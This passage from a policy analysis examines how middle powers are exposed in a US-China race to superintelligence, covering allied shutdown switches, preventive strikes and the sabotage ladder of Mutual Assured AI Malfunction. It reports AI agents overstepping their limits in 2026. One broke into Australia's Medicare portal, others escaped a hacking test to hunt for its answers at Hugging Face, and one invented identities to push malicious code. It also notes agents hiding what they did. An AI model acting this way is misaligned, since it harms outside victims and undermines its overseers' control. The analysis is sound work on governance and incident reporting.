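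A threat to destroy everything would also be hard to believe in most disputes. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and no ally would have wrecked trillions of dollars of equipment over it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that rules are more credible when they come with a range of penalties and a clear trigger for each. His possible penalties for breaking safety rules include switching off chips remotely. In a similar scheme for lost access, chips might slow down after a week and stop after a month, but work again once access returned.

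The next difficulty is deciding who could trigger the deterrent. Suppose five allies each hold a key. Each has a 60% chance of being willing to use it if America breaks the deal, and a 1% chance each year of using it by mistake or after being hacked, independently of the others.

| Keys needed | Chance that the allies act if America breaks the deal | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
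| Any one of five | 99% | about 5% |
| Any three of five | 68% | about 0.001% |
| All five | 8% | practically none |

Three keys look like the best compromise in this example, because Washington would have to win over several allies to escape punishment, and one hacked ministry could not shut down American AI. In practice, mistakes might not be independent, since a convincing false report that America had cut everyone off could mislead several governments at once.

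*AI 2040*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan explains in detail how the two superpowers would hold each other's computing power hostage but includes almost no procedures for making decisions. An allied switch would need such procedures even more, because the allies would have to agree on whether a two-day outage, a higher price or a weaker model for foreigners counted as withdrawing access.

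#### What would make it dangerous

A switch that can disable American data centres is an obvious target for China, criminals and any AI system acting to harm its operators. If hospitals and power companies relied on the same data centres, using the switch could kill people. The United States might also treat a shutdown as an act of war, which would be dangerous for allies that had just disabled the AI their own defences depended on.

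The most dangerous time could be just before the United States broke the deal. An American government planning to do so would first try to disable the switches, and allies who noticed would have to use them before they stopped working. Reversible penalties would help here too, since an ally could slow the chips, demand an inspection and restore them to full speed if its suspicion proved wrong.

No American government is likely to give France or Japan the power to turn off its most valuable industry any time soon, since the US government has just shown that it wants more control over foreign technology. Its best reason to agree would be a serious need for allied chips that it could not meet otherwise, so allies would have to ask while they still had that leverage.

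As a more modest deterrent, a country can already cut the power to an American-owned data centre on its soil without anyone's permission. That would reduce the company's capacity and revenue, which is a proportionate response to losing a licence. But American companies can keep their most important work at home, and will have more reason to do so if a host country ever cuts the power.

### The instruments compared

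| Instrument | Holder | What it could deter | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines and their maintenance | Netherlands | Withdrawal of AI access | Probably into the 2030s | Slow to take effect, and the machines need American parts |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan | Withdrawal of AI access | Shrinks as TSMC expands in Arizona | Taiwan needs American protection from China |
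| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Withdrawal of AI access | Until Micron and others can supply enough | South Korea needs American protection too |
| Nuclear weapons | Britain, France and India | Invasion or nuclear attack | At least until AI-built sensors and interceptors work, perhaps in the mid-2030s | Useless against gradual AI progress and small acts of coercion |
| Power supply to foreign-owned data centres at home | Host countries, such as the United Arab Emirates | Withdrawal of AI access | As long as companies do important work there | The owner can move the work elsewhere |
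| Shutdown rights over data centres in the United States | Nobody yet | Withdrawal of AI access, even after America no longer needs allied chips | Until America disables the switches or builds secret sites | Needs American consent, and a mistake could start a war |

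## Would the race lead to war, and would middle powers be attacked?

A country that can deter an attack on itself may still suffer in a war between the United States and China. Such a war could start before anyone had built superintelligence, because the superpower that was behind might attack to stop the other from finishing. The likelihood of this depends on how much the trailing superpower expects to lose if its rival finishes first, how much harm it would suffer from attacking, and how well it can see its rival's progress.

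### When attacking first makes sense

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that during the nuclear arms race, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place.

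The follower's choice depends on whether it expects to lose more by waiting or by striking. In an example with invented figures, the follower would lose 100 points if it had to live under a dominant rival, and it estimates that the rival has a 45% chance of reaching dominance. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore 45 points. Missile strikes on the rival's data centres would have a 60% chance of stopping the project, which would cut that expected loss to 18 points, but retaliation and the risk of a wider war would add another 30. The total of 48 points is slightly more than the loss from waiting, so the follower holds back. It would strike if it estimated the rival's chance of dominance at more than 50%.

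The same sum gives very different answers for other kinds of attack.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Cost to the attacker | The follower attacks if it puts the rival's chance of dominance above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 3 points | 10% |
| Missile strikes | 60% | 30 points | 50% |
| Large nuclear attack | 90% | 100 points | Never |

Poor information can lead a follower to strike even when the rival's project hasn't changed. Suppose the project is either close to success, with an 80% chance of dominance, or far from it, with a 10% chance. A follower that thinks these equally likely estimates a 45% chance of dominance, as in the example, and does not strike. If one alarming intelligence report convinces it that the project is 60% likely to be close to success, its estimate rises to 52% and it strikes, although it still sees a 40% chance that the project is far from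 success.

If the follower could still strike later, it would do better to wait for clearer evidence. But the rival may be burying or scattering its data centres. If that halved the chance that missiles would work, even a project that was certainly close to success would no longer be worth attacking. The follower would then have to decide, on poor evidence, whether to strike now or give up the option.

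*The Manhattan Trap* identifies three conditions under which a nuclear-armed follower would leave the leader alone. The follower might not understand what superintelligence could do, but in that case the leader has little reason to race. The leader might hide its progress, which is hard when a project needs so much electricity, construction and equipment. Or the follower might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody can spare resources for safety.

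The paper also points out that good security can give the follower more reason to attack, because the leader pulls ahead when spies cannot steal its work. A middle power that guards American models well, as a dependable access agreement would require, would therefore help protect the lead that might provoke China.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this danger could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already gives both superpowers a reason not to bid for dominance.

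Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the least to the most severe:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

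They expect the less escalatory steps to be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim might not realise one had been tampered with. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

Hardening data centres would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. The cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

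Governments would still have to maintain the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make clear in advance how it would escalate, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty limiting US and Soviet missile defences. They want governments to build the largest sites far from cities and open them to inspection, so that rivals do not bomb sites that only run chatbots. The standoff is supposed to give governments time to make these arrangements rather than last for decades.

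#### The critics and the replies

Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, he argues that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS includes the reply that a few sites still hold much of the computing power. China might also plant hidden code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and leave Washington unable to trust its own AI with military work.

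Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which to attack, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify a war. Delaney counters that vague threats can work. Russia does not know exactly which flight would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. Small attacks could also show which actions a state won't tolerate before anyone resorts to large ones. The comparison with airspace is imperfect, though, because AI research has no equivalent of a border.

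A more basic problem is that the threat of sabotage gives a state reason to hurry and to conceal its progress, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might be able to block the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the same threat gives rivals the leverage to demand inspections. That is possible, but inspections would also show rivals which targets to attack.

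Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on a standing threat to attack first. Each side's ability to retaliate kept the nuclear peace by making it pointless to attack first.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect a successful American bid for superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works.

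The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome middle powers have most reason to fear. This figure is rough, because China is less likely to attack if it expects such a refusal, and a refusal would not necessarily lead to a world war. Still, 17% is a high risk to accept for a one-in-four chance of restraint.

Mazarr proposes that the superpowers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up with the other, watches it closely and makes its own systems harder to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would force a rival to choose between war and defeat. If he is right, his plan is much safer than MAIM. But keeping up may look exactly like racing to a rival, which has most reason to strike while the other side is still hardening its data centres.

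### Speed, secrecy and miscalculation

Governments may also fight because they misread each other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung name war as one of three dangers of a race, along with defeat and loss of control. They point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its forces. AI also speeds up warfare, which leaves leaders less time to notice a mistake. A weaker state that fears a surprise attack might automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons.

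The paper gives good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow, though. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack may not destroy the rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and according to the paper, a superpower might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

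It also questions whether China is racing for superintelligence at all. Even Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It warns that American talk of a race could start one. If China is not racing, war is less likely today than the simple model suggests, but a change of mind in Beijing could raise the risk quickly.

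In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI arrived, it might also help leaders by simulating the effects of a blockade or sanctions before they acted.

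Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem. Competition already tempts companies to cut corners on safety, and he expects rapid change to produce international crises.

Kreps's case depends on her stated assumption that governments can observe enough of each other's computing power and test results to follow their progress. Most of the benefit she describes would come from this openness, which a slower race with good inspections would also provide. Clear information prevents wars that start by mistake, but it may also cause deliberate ones. In the invented example, it would stop the follower from attacking a project that was far from success but encourage an attack on one that was close.

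### What players did in simulated races

Nobody has data on real races to superintelligence, but people have simulated them in the game Intelligence Rising. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they secretly choose up to two policies and decide which AI research to fund. A facilitator then reveals the results, using scores for each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, with nearly 200 hours of play.

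Losing states started conflicts near the end of the game, but the facilitators also saw players use force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so many games ended without a single winner. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

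The games are better at suggesting how a war might start than at estimating its probability. The paper relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups of players knew more about AI than the general public, and many came from circles already worried about its risks. Players also knew that nobody would die if they attacked.

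Neither of the game's two government teams represents a middle power, so nobody plays a Dutch prime minister who refuses to stop exports or a Japanese one who closes an American base. The facilitators suspect that adding more countries might make little difference to the outcome. That may be true of who wins, but the game can show very little about how other countries would fare.

### How the war would reach other countries

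A middle power could become a target because of the facilities on its territory. The covert sabotage in MAIM's second rung includes tampering with factories that make AI chips, and most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Such countries could therefore be attacked while the superpowers were still officially at peace.

An attacker may even prefer a target in an allied country, because bombing a data centre in a smaller state might not invite American retaliation the way bombing Virginia would. In the invented example, suppose the attacker loses 10 points instead of 30 by striking an allied site. The attack would then be as attractive as missile strikes on the United States even if it had only a 20% chance of stopping the project. A site that trains frontier models or a factory that no one can replace might offer that chance, but a site that handles ordinary business traffic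 would not.

Military bases add to middle powers' exposure to attack. Japan and South Korea host American forces that China would have to consider in any war nearby. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a joint intelligence base near Alice Springs that receives data from satellites watching for missile launches. Middle powers could also be harmed without an attack on their territory. Submarine cables carry most data between continents, so a country that runs its hospitals or cyber defences on AI in foreign data centres could lose those services if someone cut the cables.

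Treaties could draw countries into a war even if nobody had attacked them. NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, so a missile strike on an American data centre would involve Canada, Britain and Germany. Each would choose its own response, but doing nothing would put the alliance in doubt. Sabotage is harder to classify than a missile strike. If an American training run failed and Washington blamed China, its allies would have to decide whether hackers had caused the failure and whether it counted as an armed attack.

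US allies might also struggle to check the facts for themselves. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing most images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Allies without their own satellites would have to rely largely on what the United States chose to show them.

#### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

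The danger to host countries is real. In the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, and notes that the data centres served customers on different sides of the world's political divisions.

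Iran's strikes show that a country far weaker than China can reach American-owned data centres in a third country. They also suggest that MAIM's distinction between dangerous AI projects and ordinary services would be hard to maintain, because the same building may hold a bank's records, a hospital's software and a military customer's models. They are not evidence that states will attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because Iran was fighting a conventional war with the United States.

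Host governments can reduce the danger without giving up the hosting business. They can keep large training sites away from cities and separate from essential public services, and require hospitals and banks to store working copies of their data in another country. The Emirates and Australia have empty land for remote sites. Singapore and the Netherlands have very little, so their best protection may be to refuse the most sensitive work.

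### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case because an attack on it could both cripple the AI race and serve China's older aim of controlling the island. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. A blockade would cut American companies off from the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan, as would a chip embargo, which Taiwan would never dare to impose.

This would let Beijing slow American AI without attacking American soil. It would still be an enormous gamble, since the United States might fight, and existing American data centres would keep running. China's companies also depend on foreign technology, but the less access they have to advanced chips, the less a war over Taiwan would hurt them. Export controls therefore have the unwelcome side effect of weakening a deterrent to war, although selling China more chips would help it to catch up.

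The AI race could cause a war over Taiwan, or a war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that competition over AI will make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Delaney, writing for IAPS, thinks Chinese attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had started in the strait.

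Japan would have little chance of staying out of a war over Taiwan, because American forces would probably operate from bases in Okinawa, and Japan's prime minister has already said that an attack on Taiwan would endanger the country. South Korea would also have to decide whether to get involved, with North Korea on its border. Even distant countries would soon run short of chips.

The usual remedy is to build chip factories outside Taiwan, as TSMC is doing in Arizona. This protects the United States more than Taiwan. A successful blockade of the island would do less damage to American AI, so China would gain less from one, but the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan. Taiwan is safest if neither superpower believes the AI race is about to end, because then neither has to act quickly.

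### A bargain between the superpowers

Both superpowers have good reasons to avoid all this. *The Manhattan Trap* describes their situation as a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. In its example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The paper's table prints the last two results the wrong way round, which would contradict its argument.)

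With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 points, the government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the government should race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. The danger of war makes a bargain easier to reach because it lowers the value of racing alone. A government that believed it could win without provoking an attack would be much harder to persuade.

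The superpowers have started to talk to each other about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

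The incident channel is much less than an agreement to limit AI, but it could still prevent a war. If an American AI system escaped from a test, as several did in 2026, and broke into a power plant that supplied Chinese data centres, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate cyberattack, the third rung of the MAIM ladder. A quick, credible explanation from Washington would help, especially if the two sides had already agreed what evidence to share.

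Middle powers would benefit from anything that made such a war less likely, even if they took no part in negotiating it. But a bargain between two superpowers can also leave others exposed. Suppose the United States and China promised, as Mazarr recommends, not to attack AI sites on each other's territory. The only targets left would then be in third countries, such as data centres in Abu Dhabi and chip factories in South Korea. Allies should ask for any such promise to cover sites in third countries, and for both superpowers to pass on warnings of serious incidents. The United States has a reason to agree to the first request, because its companies own many of those sites.

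## Who bears the risk if a superpower loses control of its AI?

Peace between the superpowers would not protect other countries if either superpower lost control of its AI. A state that races for superintelligence weighs the risk of disaster against the chance of victory, but other states would share only the disaster. Economists call this an external cost, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river pollutes the drinking water of towns downstream.

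### A gamble that pays only for the racer

Suppose a superpower can rush an AI project that has a 90% chance of staying under control. Success would be worth 50 points to the superpower and 5 to a bystander country, which would get better medicines and cheaper software. If the AI escaped control, each country would lose 100 points.

| | Superpower | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stays under control (90%) | +50 | +5 |
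| The AI escapes control (10%) | −100 | −100 |
| Expected result | +35 | −5.5 |
| Highest risk worth accepting | 33% | about 5% |

The superpower in this example counts its own loss in full and still finds the gamble attractive. If the risk is between 5% and 33%, the two countries will disagree about the project even if they agree on all the facts.

The superpower and the bystanders will also disagree about precautions. Suppose six more months of safety work would halve the risk to 5%, but would let rivals catch up and so reduce the value of success to the superpower from 50 points to 40. The superpower's expected result would fall from 35 to 33, so it skips the work. The work would have raised each bystander's expected result from −5.5 to −0.25. If there are ten bystanders, skipping it leaves the superpower 2 points better off and the bystanders more than 50 points worse off in total. This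 is one way racing could weaken safety, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns.

In principle, the superpower could get the bystanders' consent by offering each of them a little over 11 points if it succeeds, instead of 5. They would then want the gamble too. But the commitment problem applies here, because the superpower would hand over the extra points only after it had won.

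Governments usually deal with external costs by making whoever causes the damage pay for it. This works for an oil spill but much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion has the same amount at stake whether its AI does $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion. In the worst case, nobody could enforce liability at all because no courts would remain.

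### The Medicare incident

No catastrophe like that has happened, but in 2026 Australia experienced a small, well-documented incident in which a foreign company's AI did something its developer had not intended.

The system was an agent, an AI that carries out a task by itself using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government released in November.

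The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or kept its access.

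| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
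| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology at the hearing in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that giving partial information early was better. The company had sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

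OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It also told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

#### Notice

For most of the 83 days before its email, OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach. A law requiring a report within three days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by nearly four weeks, but Australia would still have waited almost two months. Developers therefore have to monitor their agents as well as report what they find. OpenAI says it now monitors training in real time, which helped it tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

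Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. The government was relying on a foreign company to find and admit its own mistake, which companies do not always do promptly. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

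#### Jurisdiction

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declined to attend the Sydney hearing. A separate Senate inquiry sent written requests to him and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California.

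Australian hacking law covers attacks from abroad that affect computers in Australia, but the main offences require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, states that the agent broke no current law and that the Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has therefore tested whether the offences apply.

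#### Remedy

OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. The government ordered a rapid review, and its scope under PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He promised mandatory incident reports and an AI regulator that can impose significant penalties, with a bill due in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

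The recommendation on reporting is more cautious. It is only that the government should "consider" a mandatory system, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so it is hard to judge whether the remedies fit the problem.

Officials will also study a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. Under an AI version, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the agent to break in. Companies that report incidents quickly should get some protection from penalties, because a government that can't detect these incidents itself shouldn't discourage companies from admitting them.

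OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They sell to Australian customers, so fines could get them to comply. A laboratory with no business in Australia would have much less reason to comply.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The Medicare breach was a limited incident that harmed no known patient, and the government fixed the problem by taking one website offline. It shows how slowly a warning can cross a border, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI system could disempower humanity.

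A more serious failure followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. They used stolen or compromised credentials and were apparently looking for answers to the test. Neither Hugging Face nor its users had any part in the test, so the attack is good evidence that such failures can spread from one organisation to another.

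Sceptics can accept all of this and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. The three incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed between 21 July and 4 August all happened in tests with weaker safeguards or unusually permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*. The agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and cheating on a test is very different from seizing power.

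There are also reasons to doubt that AI could become powerful enough. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of runaway AI progress rest on implausible assumptions about growth, since research tends to get harder as easy discoveries run out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this may be one of the strongest arguments for doubt. If he is right and progress is gradual, developers will see small failures before large ones and have time to learn from them. An AI trying to overpower a modern state would also face many of the obstacles that James Fearon describes for human attackers, such as forces it couldn't find and weapons it had never tested.

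Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, says researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, he says that in the Hugging Face attack over the summer, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

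The panel adds that stopping one attack does not prove people can reliably stop the next. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. This is the best objection to the hope that developers will learn from small failures, because they could not learn from failures that a capable system hid.

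The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that advanced agents sometimes break rules to finish a task and that their developers may not notice for weeks, but much weaker evidence that an AI could resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

In the worked example, a bystander that trusted the sceptics and put the risk at 1% would expect to gain about 4 points from the superpower's project, and so should welcome it. But if the bystander would lose 1,000 points in a disaster instead of 100, because the disaster might end the country for good, it would expect to lose about 5 points even at a 1% risk. The superpower would still expect to gain about 40. A middle power can therefore agree that catastrophe is unlikely and still reasonably object to the project.

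### Lowering the chance of disaster

A bystander can try to make the disaster less likely or prepare to suffer less from it. In the original example, with a 10% risk, halving the risk would improve the bystander's expected result from −5.5 to −0.25. Halving the damage would improve it to −0.5, which is almost as good. But preparation could not halve the damage from an AI that ended human control of the world, so only prevention would help against the worst outcomes.

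#### Testing foreign models

Testing models before release is the most direct form of prevention open to a middle power, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the leading example. By December 2025 its testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for earlier generations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. When a developer fixes such a flaw before release, people in every country are a little safer.

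However, developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. Its tests may also come too late. The agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face were in internal training or testing, so a test just before public release would have missed both attacks.

A clean test result can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs of the institute's own hacking tests, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no harm.

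These runs show that government testing carries its own risks, and a country that wants to copy the British institute will need secure facilities as well as good researchers. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do, so the runs do not show how often commercial models misbehave.

Australia is seeking closer ties with AI developers. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to share data on new models' abilities and catastrophic risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to *‘Revolutionary’: Albo Inks Massive AI Deal* (2026). Australian security agencies also want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in the country, so that the government gains "access and influence". Local training would bring some of the companies' work within reach of Australian inspectors and courts, although the companies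 could still keep their most dangerous work in the United States. Both companies say they would need changes to Australian copyright law before training models there.

#### Learning from other countries' incidents

Incident reports can limit damage and help prevent further incidents. A victim that is told quickly can fix the vulnerability, and regulators and other developers can correct the cause before a stronger model fails in the same way.

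The reports have to be comparable to serve the second purpose. Eurasia Review's article suggests that each one should record the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. American agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October, but mainly for organisations that train or test the agents. A security executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that the practices do not address outsiders, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four American companies disclosed between July and October reached them. His company sells security services, but the gap is real, and it matters most to foreign victims.

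European rules could have a different gap. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) warned that draft guidance on reporting serious incidents assumed that a single AI system would cause each one. That assumption does not fit agents that work together or react to one another.

Middle powers could agree on a single reporting form and share the reports they receive, as the Call for Control proposes, so that a report to Australia would also alert Canada and Germany.

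### Limiting the damage

A government can secure its own systems without anyone's permission. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and then four more days to confirm the flaw, which would have given a hostile agent plenty of time to exploit it.

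The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* first recommends that each organisation make a named executive responsible for AI risks, and that boards accept occasional brief outages of online services so that staff can repair flaws faster. In the Medicare case, executives had to discuss the effects of taking the portal offline before they did it, and an agreement made in advance would have saved time.

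Better security would probably have kept out the Medicare agent, whose method Kwon described as not very sophisticated. It could also slow a more dangerous system that needed to break into other computers to copy itself or get more computing power. But one country's defences do little to stop an AI that can spread through countries with weaker security, and nobody knows how to secure a network against a superintelligence.

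Emergency planning can start with what went wrong in September. OpenAI's email reached an inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody told the AI Safety Institute until an adviser in the minister's office asked whether anyone had. A plan would name an office that answers at any hour, the official who can disconnect a service, and a contact at each frontier company. It would also list the services that must keep running without foreign AI.

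Canada began planning for much worse. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, brought about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers from CIGI describe five possible worlds in 2030:

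- AI progress stalls near today's level.
- Advanced AI is mostly controllable but leaves society open to large failures.
- Several actors control superintelligent systems and compete.
- One actor controls the only superintelligence.
- One or more superintelligences escape control.

The report's suggested responses to the first two worlds include measures a government can take at home, such as stronger cyber defences and help for people who lose their jobs. For uncontrolled superintelligence, it suggests only international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it. It contains no plan for living through that scenario, probably because no credible plan exists.

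It recommends that governments prepare for superintelligence to arrive within five years, and warns that it could arrive in as little as one or two. If the United States and China will not cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations of an agreement that the two could join later. Those governments could do much of this work without either superpower's consent, such as defining dangerous levels of capability and deciding who would authorise a system above them.

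## Would a dominant power respect other states' sovereignty?

A superpower could win the AI race without a war, keep its AI under control and still take away other countries' independence. Canada, Japan and Germany would have to rely on the winner's restraint. Some kinds of interference would tempt the winner much more than others.

### Degrees of domination

The mildest form of domination is economic dependence. A country buys its AI from the dominant power on whatever terms that power sets, but still makes its own laws.

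Foreign control over a country's military tools is more serious. India bought Rafale fighter jets from France, but France kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare systems. Gupta reports that India therefore needs French permission to fit its own weapons. A supplier of military AI could also slow the service down, make it less accurate or substitute an older model, and then blame a technical fault.

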